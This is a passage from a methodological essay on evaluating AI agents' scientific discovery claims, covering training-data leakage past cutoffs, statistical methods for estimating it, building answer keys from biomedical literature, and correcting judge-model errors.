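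Part of talkie's weakness comes from the tests. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a twin of talkie on modern web text with the same amount of computation. The twin did better, but removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap on knowledge. Most of the weakness is real, though. Talkie can write only one-line programs or make small changes to the examples it sees. On *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past, talkie's conversational version scored 22.6 on knowledge, against 98.2 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash.

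These models can still contain knowledge from after their cutoffs. Levine and colleagues call them "contamination-free by construction", but report that talkie has knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Luo and colleagues asked several such models about events after their cutoffs and found that at most 0.9% of the answers showed knowledge of the event. That rate may understate the leakage, because even talkie, the best of them, gave fully correct answers about only 34.5% of the events before its cutoff. Fine-tuning can also introduce later knowledge. Levine and colleagues used Claude models to judge talkie's answers and to hold practice conversations with it, and an earlier version wrote in listicles after this training. Luo and colleagues avoided most of this by restricting answers to words from an old source passage and a short list of words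 such as "the".

Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an "Einstein Test" in February 2026. It would train an AI system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis would count a system that succeeded as artificial general intelligence. The journalist 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, describes an early attempt by Michael Hla, an independent researcher, with a model trained on text from before 1900. Hla told the model about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and about an elevator thought experiment that had helped lead Einstein to general relativity. The model mostly failed, though it once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta.

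We can infer little about current AI from the failure, because the model was so weak. A success would also be hard to interpret. Hassabis's test is to replicate one famous discovery, and the examiners already know the answer. Hla's elevator shows how easily they can supply a hint. The training text would also have to be cleaner than anyone has yet managed. A law from 1964 got into a collection that was supposed to end in 1913, and a paper from 1915 could get in too.

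## Measuring the leakage that remains

Evaluators usually look for leftover leakage by comparing a model's scores on papers from before and after its training cutoff. If the model does worse on the later papers, they conclude that memory was helping it on the earlier ones. The check is easy to run because it needs only dates, but a drop can have several causes.

Cui (2026), in *InquiTree*, used the check to argue that AI agents falter when they face "truly novel scientific problems". Cui turned 30 neuroscience papers into interactive exercises. The agent learns a paper's topic, proposes a research question and designs a study. Software matches each proposal to the questions and studies in the real paper, gives hints when nothing matches, and reports the results. The agent then writes its conclusions, and a judge model compares them with the paper's. Every model except DeepSeek-R1 did worse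 on papers published after its training cutoff.

This evidence is thin because, with 30 papers, one side of each comparison has 15 or fewer, and Cui gives the size of the drop only in a chart. The agents may also have remembered the older papers or known more of their background, or the newer papers may have been harder. Cui accepts that the cause remains open and asks for stricter controls.

### Recent knowledge looks like memory

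*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) argues that a larger sample wouldn't solve the problem. A model whose training data ends in December 2024 has memorised no outcomes from early 2025 or late 2026, but it should still forecast early 2025 better because its background knowledge is less out of date. Zhang and Stadie call this legitimate advantage recency.

Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score (squared error, so lower is better) and measured how much each model improved on the crowd's forecast. Each model got only questions settled at least 30 days after its stated training cutoff, so it should not have been able to remember any of the answers. They then split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five models still did significantly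 better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061, and an evaluator using the common check would have taken this difference for leakage.

The gaps depended on how long a period the questions covered. When Zhang and Stadie gave all five models the same questions, from March to July 2026, no gap exceeded 0.017 and none was significant. They also take this as support for the stated training cutoffs, arguing that a model with undeclared later training data would have kept its gap. But if GPT-5.5, whose stated cutoff is 1 December 2025, had really been trained on data running into February 2026, dropping the questions from before March would have removed the evidence.

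Their main argument is a proof that doesn't depend on this experiment. Leakage is the difference between the model's actual score on questions from before the training cutoff and the score it would have had without remembering any outcomes. An evaluator can observe only the actual score. Suppose the model's average Brier score on these questions is 0.15, where 0 is perfect and 1 means always certain and always wrong. Leakage could be zero, if the model is good at these questions, or 0.85, if it would have been certain and wrong on every question without its memory. The second explanation is absurd, but the scores are consistent with it and with any value in between. Scores from after the cutoff don't narrow this range, because the model's skill without memory could have been different on earlier questions. More questions don't narrow it either, since they only measure the 0.15 more precisely.

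For the same reason, steady scores don't show that a test is free of leakage. Memory could raise scores on older questions just enough to hide that those questions were harder. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026), a test of research ideas, offers three checks to rule out memorisation. One is that scores hardly change with the gap between a model's training cutoff and a paper's date. That check adds little, and a better argument is that nearly all the models had training cutoffs earlier than the papers' dates. The steady scores in Mao's four-cutoff comparison can't rule out leakage at the earlier cutoffs either.

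The check can also miss papers known to be in a model's training data. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write 1,643 questions based on mathematics and physics papers. Eight models did slightly better on papers from after their training cutoffs, by 2.2 percentage points on average. But on fill-in-the-blank questions made from the abstracts of some of the same papers, the three models tested did 0.7 to 2.3 points worse after the cutoff. The researchers then took 40 papers from the published training data of another model, OLMo 2, and estimated which training documents had most influenced its answers. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the model-written ones. Rewording may have made memory less useful, so the steady scores may be partly accurate. A discovery claim is more like a reworded question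 than a blanked-out abstract, so an evaluator shouldn't expect memory to cause an obvious drop in scores after the cutoff.

Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026) interpret a drop after the cutoff more cautiously in *Reconstruction*. They gave models the earlier references from a published paper and asked them to work out the paper's idea. Single models matched the idea 2.7 percentage points more often for papers from before a common training cutoff than for later ones, and a team of models did so 8.5 points more often. Chen and colleagues warn against attributing these gaps to memory, because the two sets differ in their papers and mix of fields. They put more weight on the results for the later papers, where the team still matched the idea 31% of the time.

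### How much a partial memory is worth

An evaluator who knows that a model has seen a paper still doesn't know how much this raised the model's score. *PaperScorer* (2026) tests how well models predict whether papers will be accepted. Given only titles, GPT-5.5 classed 30% of papers from a 2025 machine learning conference as familiar, but only 7% from the 2026 edition, which came after its training cutoff. Its predictions were no more accurate for the papers it classed as familiar. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes a related test, which measures how strongly a model recalls each outcome and checks whether its forecasts are better where recall is stronger. A positive result is evidence of leakage, but it doesn't show how much the leakage raised the score.

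Zhang and Stadie derive a formula for the gain. Let p be the forecast the model would have made honestly and y the outcome (1 or 0). Suppose memory pulls the forecast a fraction w of the way from p to y:

actual forecast = (1 − w)p + wy

The remaining error is then (1 − w)(p − y), so the Brier score falls from (p − y)² to (1 − w)²(p − y)². The gain is the difference:

gain = (p − y)² × [1 − (1 − w)²] = (p − y)² × w(2 − w)

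Suppose a model without leakage would have given a 40% chance to an event that then happened. Its Brier score would have been (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36.

| Pull towards the answer (w) | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.36 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 58% | 0.18 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.09 | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

Squaring gives large errors the most weight, so the first part of a correction improves the score more than the last. Even a faint memory can therefore distort a score a lot.

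The other factor, (p − y)², is large only when the model's forecast without leakage would have been far from the outcome. If the model would have given the correct outcome a 95% probability anyway, perfect memory improves its score by only 0.0025. The same amount of memory improves the score far more on some questions than on others, so an average leakage rate over all questions can be misleading. This matters for discovery claims because the predictions that look most impressive are the ones a model without leakage would probably have missed.

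The 75% figure doesn't apply to hit rates, though. If an agent would make a correct prediction with probability p without relying on memory, and reproduces a remembered answer with probability w, memory raises its chance of a hit by w(1 − p), so halving w halves the gain.

### Looking for a jump at the training cutoff

To estimate leakage, an evaluator needs information from outside the scores. One source is the date of the training cutoff. Economists call the method regression discontinuity:

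1. Collect questions settled shortly before and shortly after the training cutoff.
2. Fit a trend to the model's scores on each side.
3. Extend both trends to the cutoff and measure the jump between them.

The method assumes that skill that doesn't come from memorisation changes gradually. Scores can decline over months as the outcomes get more recent, but this shouldn't make them fall suddenly on one date. Memorisation can, because the memorised outcomes stop at the cutoff. In most of their tests, Zhang and Stadie compare average scores from the 90 days before the cutoff with those from the 90 days after it, instead of fitting trends. They often subtract a reference model's scores first.

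The result applies only to questions near the cutoff. A model may have memorized events from three years before the cutoff much better than events from the last month, because people had more time to write about them, so a small jump doesn't rule out leakage on older questions. The jump also shrinks if some outcomes were practically settled before their official date, since the model can then do well on questions just after the cutoff without having memorized the results. If something else changes at the cutoff, such as the difficulty of the questions, its effect can look like leakage.

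### Comparing with a clean control model

The other approach uses a second model that can't have seen the outcomes. Economists call it difference-in-differences:

1. Choose a control model whose training data ends before any of the test questions were settled.
2. Give both models the same questions.
3. Measure how far each model's score falls across the tested model's training cutoff.
4. Subtract the control's fall from the tested model's fall.

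The control can be worse overall. The assumption is that without leakage, both scores would have changed by the same amount.

This can fail if the control is too weak. A model that knows very little gains little from fresh background knowledge, so its score hardly changes, and the method counts the tested model's recency as leakage. Zhang and Stadie demonstrated this with Qwen3.5-35B. With GPT-5 as the control, the estimate was 0.020, but with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo it rose to 0.055. (Neither was significantly different from zero.)

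If the control's score falls too much, the method can hide leakage. A clearly negative estimate suggests that the control doesn't match. On programming problems, Zhang and Stadie got −11.9 percentage points for GPT-5, which they treat as a failure of the assumption, not a measurement of leakage. An evaluator can check for such mismatches by comparing the two models over a period that neither could have memorised.

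Models with yearly training cutoffs can serve as controls if they are strong enough. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes one such family and uses it to measure leakage. For each year, the researchers predicted share returns with the version whose training data ended the year before, and again with the version trained on data up to 2024. The Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, was 3.20 with the earlier versions and 3.65 with the 2024 version. Outsiders cannot make this comparison for a company's commercial model, because they would have to retrain it without the later data.

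*IdeaTaste* (2026), a study of models' taste in research, uses papers by human researchers for comparison instead of a second model. Only one of the recent models it tested had a stated training cutoff that allowed a before-and-after comparison. That model matched the citations of papers from after its cutoff better than those of earlier papers. The human papers showed the same change, so the cause was probably the papers and not the model. This comparison controls well for differences between papers, but it can't remove the effect of recency, because human researchers keep learning after a model's training cutoff.

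### Tests with planted leakage

Zhang and Stadie tested their methods on leakage they had created. They gave two copies of Qwen3.5-35B the same extra training on about 95 million tokens of text, including invented news articles about forecasting questions. The articles stated the outcomes, but Zhang and Stadie removed these from the second model's training text, so it gained the background knowledge without the answers. They randomly assigned each of 988 questions to have its article appear 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 times.

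The difference between the two models rose steadily with the number of copies, from about zero with no copies to 0.063 with 64. At 64 copies, it was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula predicted most results well but overestimated the difference on the hardest questions, where the model made less use of the copies.

The jump method also detected the planted cutoff. The model that had read the outcomes showed a jump of 0.052. The other copy's jump was 0.012, which was within the range of chance. But the true gain per question was 0.024, less than half the measured jump, partly because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", which made the model lean towards "no" on everything. This did little harm to its forecasts before the cutoff but made its later ones worse, which enlarged the jump. A jump can therefore reveal leakage without giving the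 right amount to subtract from a score.

These results come from one model with a short period of extra training. Zhang and Stadie also reanalysed Hubble, a set of models that other researchers trained from scratch with test questions planted in their training data. One copy of a question raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, 16 copies by 21 points and 256 copies by 40 points. But Hubble's questions have no dates, so they can't show whether the methods separate memory from recency.

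### Results on current models

Zhang and Stadie compared the scores of five models before and after July 2025, with GPT-5 as the control. The last column gives the smallest effect that each comparison would have detected about 80% of the time.

| Model | Simple before-and-after gap | Estimated leakage | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.098 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.024 | −0.016 | 0.047 |
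| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.006 | −0.034 | 0.062 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.009 | −0.031 | 0.052 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.039 | 0.000 | 0.046 |

All five had positive gaps, but none had significant leakage after the correction. They could still have had some leakage, because the planted articles added only 0.024 per question on average, and none of these comparisons could reliably have detected an effect that small. Qwen3.5's developer gives its training cutoff only as 2026, so its leakage could also have been equally large before and after July 2025, the cutoff used here.

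Using the jump method with other companies' recent models as controls, Zhang and Stadie found no significant jump for DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. They had a better comparison for GPT-5.5 because ForecastBench, the source of their questions, had kept forecasts that two older OpenAI models made before the outcomes existed. Compared with these forecasts, GPT-5.5 showed a jump of 0.078 at its training cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124).

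The comparison with other companies' models gave only 0.034, possibly because those models had later training cutoffs and had memorized some of the same outcomes. The 0.078 is good evidence of some leakage, but it depends on only 60 questions from before the cutoff. Jumps of up to 0.048 sometimes appeared at dates when no model had a cutoff. The planted test showed that 0.078 may also overstate the leakage.

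The jump method detected leakage in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on older programming problems, where other researchers had already documented it. Their success rates showed excess drops of 9.0 and 9.5 percentage points at their own training cutoffs. Adjusting for difficulty made Claude's result borderline.

### A worked example with new links

The control method could also estimate leakage in a test of discovery claims, but an evaluator would need two separate rounds of predictions. A forecasting question has a date whether the answer is yes or no, but a predicted link that never comes true has no date, so the evaluator can't sort misses into "before" and "after".

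Suppose the tested model's training data ends in June 2025. In the first round, it reads the literature up to June 2024 and picks 1,000 links from a list of candidates. The evaluator scores them against papers from the following twelve months, which the model could have read in training. The second round moves every date forward by a year, so the model can't have read the papers that score it. A control model whose training data ends in June 2024 does both rounds with the same literature and the same lists. These results are invented:

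| Model | Hit rate, first round | Hit rate, second round | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 40% | 25% | 15 points |
| Control | 22% | 17% | 5 points |

Leakage accounts for an estimated 10 points of the tested model's 15-point drop, because the control also fell by 5 points without exposure to the answers in either round (15 − 5 = 10). Under the common check, all 15 points would be attributed to leakage. Subtracting the 10 points from the tested model's first-round hit rate of 40% gives a corrected rate of 30%.

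If the predictions are independent, the 95% interval for the leakage runs from about 5 to 15 points. With only 200 predictions per model in each round, it would run from about −2 to 22, so the evaluator couldn't rule out zero leakage.

The estimate also depends on whether the control's drop is applied to the tested model in points or as a proportion. The control's hit rate fell by 5 points, which was 23% of its starting value. If the tested model's hit rate without leakage had also fallen by 23%, it would have started at about 32%, and leakage would be only 8 points. The evaluator should choose between points and proportions before seeing the results.

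Several conditions must hold for the method to carry over from forecasting:

- Both models must use the same agent software and candidate lists, and make the same number of predictions. Otherwise, one hit rate could fall because that model moved to harder topics.
- Both rounds must allow the same time for confirmation, since links with longer to come true will produce more hits.
- The evaluator must date each link by its first public appearance, including preprints.
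- The control must respond to fresh literature in much the same way as the tested model. The evaluator can partly check this with a third round, scored on papers that neither model could have read.
- Neither model may change between rounds or use live search.

When an agent can use live search, pages containing later information can raise its scores in both rounds. If both scores rise equally, the leakage cancels out of the estimate, so an evaluator who allows search has to measure it separately. *OracleProto* (2026) reports an audit of 10,000 search results that had passed a date filter. A language model found later facts in 137 of them (1.37%), and human reviewers confirmed every one. Even this low rate could matter, because an agent may read many results for each prediction and needs only one that reveals the answer.

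## Building the answer key and matching predictions to it

Nobody keeps a list of the discoveries scientists made after the cutoff, so evaluators have to build the answer key from a substitute they can collect, such as pairs of concepts that papers began to mention together, or links in a database.

### Where the entries come from

#### Concepts that first appear together

The easiest answer key to build contains every pair of concepts that appeared together in a paper after the cutoff and never did before. Compiling it takes only a list of concepts and some computing time, but most of the entries are worthless. In Moreau's examples from Medline's subject headings, Ebolavirus appears with professional burnout, which Moreau attributes to chance, and Alzheimer's disease appears with the elderly, which is uninformative. An agent could score a hit by predicting either pair.

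*Mining impactful discoveries from the biomedical literature* (Moreau, Hardiman and colleagues, 2024) estimated how many entries are real discoveries. After removing generic concepts and near-synonyms, the researchers took the 9,092 most frequently mentioned pairs that first appeared between 1990 and 2020. One of them then looked up 100 randomly chosen pairs and the 100 most frequent pairs on Google Scholar. Excluding unclear cases, 30% of the random pairs were discoveries, compared with 18% of the most frequent ones, many of which linked Covid-19 to something general, such as emotional stress. An ordinary key of this kind probably contains a smaller share of real discoveries, because the researchers had already dropped all pairs with fewer than 100 mentions to reduce noise. The percentages are rough because they depend on one person's judgment and a third of the random sample was unclear.

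#### Relations extracted from sentences

Preiss and Stevenson used SemRep, a program from the US National Library of Medicine, in their replications. It finds medical concepts in a sentence and uses the grammar to work out how they are related, producing statements such as "aspirin treats headache". It doesn't link two concepts just because they appear in the same abstract. In *Exploring relation types for literature-based discovery* (2015), Preiss, Stevenson and Gaizauskas used it to collect about 1.2 million new pairs from papers published between 2006 and 2010.

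*Indirect association and ranking hypotheses for literature based discovery* (Henry and McInnes, 2019) cites figures showing that 73% to 96% of the relations SemRep extracts are correct, depending on the type of relation, but that it finds only 55% to 70% of the relations in the text. If SemRep misses a relation in a later paper, a real discovery is missing from the key. If it misses one in an earlier paper, an old link can enter the key as new. Henry and McInnes found that over half of the supposedly new pairs in one SemRep key had already appeared together in Medline before the cutoff. They consider this acceptable as long as the methods under test use only SemRep's output. An AI agent doesn't meet that condition, because it can read the papers themselves.

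Evaluators often reduce a claim to a pair of concepts and discard the verb that links them. They should keep the verb when testing an AI agent, because its predictions can include the direction of an effect.

#### Curated databases

Biologists maintain databases of links that specialists have checked, such as those between genes and diseases. *Dyport* (Tyagin and Safro, 2023) combines eight of these databases into a test set for systems that generate hypotheses. This removes many of the uninformative links. In a network of links extracted by SemRep, the most connected concept was "Patients", with 81,631 connections, followed by "Therapeutic procedure" and "Cells". The most connected concept in *Dyport* was interleukin-6, a protein involved in inflammation.

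Links are hard to date. Tyagin and Safro dated each link by the first abstract that mentions both concepts, and left out links that no abstract mentions. If that first mention was a coincidence, the link is dated too early, and a real discovery made after the cutoff can be placed before it.

#### Discoveries picked by experts

Pyysalo and colleagues tried time slicing on LION, their system for cancer research, but gave it up because they couldn't tell meaningful pairs from arbitrary ones. Instead, they built a key by hand, surveying journals from 2006 to 2016 and choosing 50 candidate discoveries that fitted the A-B-C pattern. They kept 16 for which, at some earlier date, at least 100 papers mentioned A with B and at least 100 mentioned B with C, while few or none mentioned A with C. Experts on the project then removed those that seemed too obvious or not new enough.

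Five discoveries were left. One connects two proteins, NOTCH1 and C/EBPβ, through senescence, the state in which cells permanently stop dividing. These are much better entries than Ebola and burnout but, like Swanson's links, they are too few to give a useful hit rate. The selection also removed discoveries that a system like LION could not have made, so we can't infer from a good score how common those are.

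#### Links that later became important

Moreau and colleagues tried to improve on simple co-occurrence. For each year, they multiplied the share of papers on concept A that also mention B by the share of papers on B that also mention A. They smoothed these values over five years and kept only the concept pairs whose value rose exceptionally from one year to the next.

The same researcher judged 44% of a random sample of these pairs to be discoveries, and 38% of the 100 with the biggest surges. The improvement from 30% to 44% in the random samples could be chance (p = 0.10), but the improvement from 18% to 38% probably isn't (p = 0.006). More than half of the entries still weren't discoveries. The first surge came on average 7.6 years after the first joint mention, so this kind of key needs a long scoring period. It also leaves out discoveries that the field neglected, which Moreau and colleagues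 admit may be the ones literature-based discovery is best suited to finding.

Dyport gives each link a weight instead of dropping the less important ones. The weight is the average of six percentile ranks:

importance = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₆) ÷ 6

The ranks cover how often papers mention the link, how often other papers cite those papers, how much the link helps a model predict the next year's links, two measures of its position in the network, and how little the two concepts' surroundings overlapped beforehand. Mentions and citations are moderately correlated (0.48), but no other pair correlates above 0.17, so the weight averages several quite different ideas of importance. Tyagin and Safro divided the links into three bands by weight and found that systems tended to do worse on the more important ones. A plain hit rate can hide this because it counts easy, minor links as much as major ones.

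| Kind of key | Size in the example | Main errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First joint appearance | 47 million pairs across all years of Medline | Most entries are not discoveries | Computing time |
| SemRep relations | 1.2 million new pairs in five years | 4–27% of relations wrong, 30–45% missed | Computing time |
| Curated databases | 30,000 to 730,000 links from each of eight databases | Gaps and uncertain dates | Matching names across databases; curators have done the rest |
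| Experts' choice | 5 discoveries | Few bad entries, but far too few in total | A survey of ten years of journals, plus expert review |
| Surging links | 9,092 links | Over half not discoveries, neglected ones missing | Computing time and years of extra waiting |

### The same predictions under different keys

Preiss and colleagues scored one set of predictions against three answer keys. They extracted relations from the later papers with SemRep, ReVerb (which looks for relations expressed by verbs) and the Stanford parser (which analyses grammar). The largest key contained every pair found by at least one program, the next those found by at least two, and the smallest those found by all three. The table shows the results for about 198 million predictions derived from SemRep relations in papers from 2000 to 2005.

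| Pairs found by | Entries in the key | Hits | Hit rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any program | 1,964,016 | 1,268,934 | 0.64% | 65% |
| At least two | 98,747 | 74,508 | 0.038% | 75% |
| All three | 4,106 | 3,781 | 0.0019% | 92% |

The hit rate is over 300 times higher with the largest key than with the smallest, but recall is lower. Only 5% of the pairs in the largest key came from more than one program, so the programs mostly extracted different relations from the papers.

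The choice of key had less effect on which method ranked first. Preiss and colleagues compared six ways of generating predictions, using a score that combines hit rate and recall. Their published table puts ReVerb first under the middle key and the Stanford parser first under the other two. But that ReVerb score doesn't match the counts printed beside it. When the score is recalculated from those counts, the Stanford parser comes first under all three keys, and the order of all six methods is the same under each. This isn't very strong evidence that rankings are stable, because the same three programs produced all the keys and the three best sets of predictions.

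Henry and McInnes used keys that had less in common, and the ranking of methods did change. One of their methods compares everything that papers mention alongside A with everything they mention alongside C. With a key of first joint appearances and a 2000 cutoff, this comparison did only slightly better than random, and counting the intermediate terms worked best. With a SemRep key and a 2010 cutoff, the comparison method came first.

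The SemRep key may have been easy because a method could score well on it just by favoring common concepts. The key mixed 4,319 new pairs with 4,319 random ones, and the random pairs contained much rarer concepts. The first concept in a new pair occurred about 628,000 times on average in the earlier literature, compared with about 83,000 for a random pair. The two tests also gave the methods different data to work from, so the key may not be the only reason for the reversal.

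Tyagin and Safro tested AGATHA, a system that predicts links by text mining, against three answer keys of equal size. They measured its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random true link above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Source of the true links | AGATHA's AUC |
|---|---|
| SemRep relations | 0.886 |
| Curated links that appear in abstracts | 0.715 |
| Curated links not found in abstracts | 0.579 |

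AGATHA scored very well on links that another text-mining program found, but little better than guessing on curated links that text mining missed. The gap was especially large for links between genes, where the scores were 0.858, 0.612 and 0.530. The links in the last row have no dates, so some may have been known before the cutoff. But the drop from the first row to the second still shows that a key built with the same tools as the system can make the system look better than it is. Where possible, an evaluator should score the predictions against two keys from different kinds of source, and choose both keys before seeing any results.

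### How long to keep looking

A prediction that counts as a miss after one year may be a hit after five. Pu, Beck and Verspoor (2023), in *Graph embedding-based link prediction for literature-based discovery in Alzheimer's Disease*, measured the difference with 20 yearly tests. In the earliest, a system used papers up to 2001 and the researchers scored its top predictions against papers from 2002. They counted 276 misses, but 258 of these pairs (93%) had appeared together by 2021. Later tests left less time for this to happen:

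| Year used for scoring | Misses in that year | Had appeared by 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 276 | 258 (93%) |
| 2007 | 480 | 417 (87%) |
| 2012 | 1,515 | 854 (56%) |
| 2017 | 1,057 | 202 (19%) |
| 2019 | 752 | 51 (7%) |

Pu and colleagues conclude that the system made meaningful predictions that the one-year test didn't count as hits. That is probably true of some predictions, but the earliest test covered only 607 concepts, all from papers about one disease, and a hit required only that two of them appear in the same title or abstract. Many random pairs from such a list would also appear together within two decades. The article doesn't give the rate for random pairs over the longer period, so we can't tell how much of the increase reflects skill. The system's vocabulary also included non-medical terms such as "hour", "week" and "is part of".

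A very short window has a different bias because papers that appear a few months after the cutoff report work that was already under way. An agent can get predictions right by guessing which projects are nearly finished. The best practice is to fix several windows in advance, such as one, three and five years, and to score random predictions over the same windows.

### Matching links

When predictions are pairs of concepts, the main difficulty in matching them is identifying which concept each name refers to. "p53" and "TP53" refer to the same gene, while "DBP" can mean diastolic blood pressure or a particular protein. Evaluators usually convert names to the identifiers in a medical thesaurus, but this can create duplicates. Pu and colleagues found that calcium had two identifiers in their network because two programs had labelled it. Merging 77 such duplicates changed their scores by less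 than 1%.

Duplicates could matter more in Dyport, because Tyagin and Safro include every combination when a database concept corresponds to several thesaurus identifiers. If one concept in a link has two identifiers and the other has three, the link becomes six entries, which the evaluator should merge.

### Matching written hypotheses

An AI agent's hypothesis may run to a paragraph, and no list of identifiers can settle whether a later paper bears it out. The usual procedure combines a search with a judge model:

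1. Search the later literature for each hypothesis and keep the closest papers, perhaps 20. Searching by both keywords and embeddings catches more papers than either alone.
2. Give the judge the hypothesis, its frozen criteria and one of the papers. The judge decides whether the paper supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or doesn't test it, and quotes the passage it relied on.
3. If the judge gives a score instead of a verdict, turn the score into a yes or no with a threshold.
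4. Combine the verdicts by a fixed rule. For example, a hypothesis might count as a hit if at least one paper supports it and none contradicts it, with a separate category for mixed evidence.

If the search fails to return the right paper, the prediction counts as a miss however good the judge is. This happened to one of Mao's questions when other papers pushed the relevant ones out of the top eight results. An evaluator can measure the problem by checking how often the search returns papers that people have already matched to hypotheses.

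Retrieving more papers helps, but it also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 2% of the papers that don't support a hypothesis. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that a false hypothesis gets at least one supporting verdict is 15% with eight papers (1 − 0.98⁸) and 33% with 20. In practice, mistakes tend to cluster on vague hypotheses, so the figures would be somewhat lower. Still, a judge that seems very accurate on individual papers can be quite inaccurate on whole hypotheses, so the evaluator should measure the error rate of the whole procedure.

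With a lower threshold, the evaluator finds more true matches but also accepts more false ones. The evaluator should choose the threshold using human-labelled hypotheses that don't count towards the final score. A developer who sets it after seeing the scores can pick the result, as Jiang's similarity thresholds showed.

### Checking the judge

Five controls help to show how far to trust the matches:

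- **Wrong papers.** Swap the papers between hypotheses, as Mao did, and count how many the judge accepts. The papers should come from the same field, because rejecting a paper about volcanoes is too easy.
- **Reversed hypotheses.** Change "reduces" to "increases" and keep the same papers. A judge that still finds support is probably matching topics and ignoring the results.
- **A second judge.** Use a model from another developer and report the scores under both, though agreement between models was weak reassurance in Mao's test.
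- **Human raters.** Have at least two specialists label a random sample without knowing which system wrote each hypothesis or what the judge decided. The sample should include hypotheses that the judge rejected.
- **Frozen prompts.** Freeze the judge's version, instructions, threshold and search settings along with the predictions.

The controls with wrong papers and reversed hypotheses are particularly useful because some models answer yes too readily. Tyagin and Safro asked BioGPT, a biomedical language model from 2022, whether pairs of concepts were related. Half of the pairs were true links. BioGPT gave no clear answer for about 40% of the pairs and answered yes for the vast majority of the rest. Today's models are far better, but a judge with even a slight bias toward yes would raise every system's hit rate.

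### Correcting for the judge's errors

If the evaluator knows how often the judge is wrong, simple algebra can correct the hit rate. Let t be the true hit rate, s the share of true matches that the judge recognises and f the share of false matches that it accepts. The observed hit rate includes both kinds:

observed = t × s + (1 − t) × f

Solving for t gives:

t = (observed − f) ÷ (s − f)

Suppose the judge accepts 80% of true matches (s) and 20% of false ones (f), and reports a hit rate of 30%. The true rate is (0.30 − 0.20) ÷ (0.80 − 0.20), or about 17%. In a set of 600 predictions, about 100 would be true matches, and the judge would accept 80 of them. It would also accept 100 of the 500 false ones, so more than half of its 180 reported hits would be wrong. There are so many wrong hits because false matches outnumber true ones five to one in the full set.

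The corrected rate is very sensitive to f. The table keeps the observed rate at 30% and s at 80%.

| False matches accepted (f) | Corrected hit rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 25% | 9% |
| 30% | 0% |

If the judge accepts 10 of 50 false matches, the estimate of f is 20%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 33%. The corrected hit rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 27%, even if s is exactly right. Several hundred false matches would be a better test, and they are easy to produce by swapping papers. A negative corrected rate means that the judge accepted a smaller share of the predictions than the estimated f, so either the true rate is close to zero or the estimate of f is too high.

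Judge errors can also hide real skill. If the same judge gives random predictions an observed hit rate of 24%, the agent's 30% is an apparent lift of only 1.25. After correction, the agent's rate is about 17% and the random rate is about 7%, a lift of 2.5. This correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both sets of predictions. But Mao's judge accepted wrong papers more often for some systems' questions than for others', so an evaluator should estimate s and f separately for each system.

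Using the formula also requires knowing which matches are true. When human raters hardly agree, as in Mao's study, the evaluator has no reliable standard for calculating s or f.

### Published findings and true ones

Even a perfect judge can establish only what papers report. Some entries in any answer key will be false because published findings can be wrong. Studies may be too small, and later work may overturn them. Pu and colleagues note that scientists can reject a link after proposing it, but their test treats every link as permanent once it appears. An agent that predicted a popular mistake would be scored as correct. Requiring two independent studies for each entry would remove some of these mistakes, but the key would be smaller and evaluators would have to wait longer for it.

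A prediction can also be true without appearing in the key, because nobody has looked. When Pyysalo and colleagues examined 50 of LION's open-search answers that differed from the expected ones, they judged 17 to be potential new links. A test with a single right answer would have counted all 17 as wrong. These were only plausible suggestions, but in another case the researchers went further. They wanted to know whether arsenic raises levels of a protein called autotaxin. PubMed, the public database that includes Medline, contained no paper mentioning both. LION suggested a connection through a gene called Nrf2, and an experiment on cells confirmed that arsenic has this effect. Had they not run the experiment, a key built from PubMed would have counted the prediction as a miss. (This was a closed search, so LION doesn't deserve credit for thinking of the pair.)

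The hit rate therefore depends partly on what scientists choose to study. An agent whose predictions were all true would score 60% on breast cancer and 5% on a rare disease if researchers tested and published those shares of its predictions. An agent could also raise its score by learning which topics attract funding, without getting any better at telling true predictions from false ones.

Defenders of time slicing can reply that we can at least observe whether a link appears in later papers, so anyone can repeat the count and a prediction can fail. Henry and McInnes likewise write that the presence or absence of links is easier to assess quantitatively than whether the links are true and novel discoveries.

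This is a good reason to prefer time slicing to opinion, particularly for comparing agents on the same topics, because researchers' choices affect them all in similar ways. It is a weaker reason to treat a hit rate as the share of an agent's ideas that are true. Estimating that share would require directly testing a random sample of the predictions, including the ones that later papers ignored. Laboratory tests of even 20 randomly chosen misses would give a rough idea of how many true predictions the answer key leaves out.

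## Base rates: how often trivial and random predictions come true

A guesser who knows only which topics are popular will get some predictions right, because hit rates depend partly on what scientists choose to study. An evaluator should find out how many that guesser gets right before crediting an agent with insight.

### Why links come true without insight

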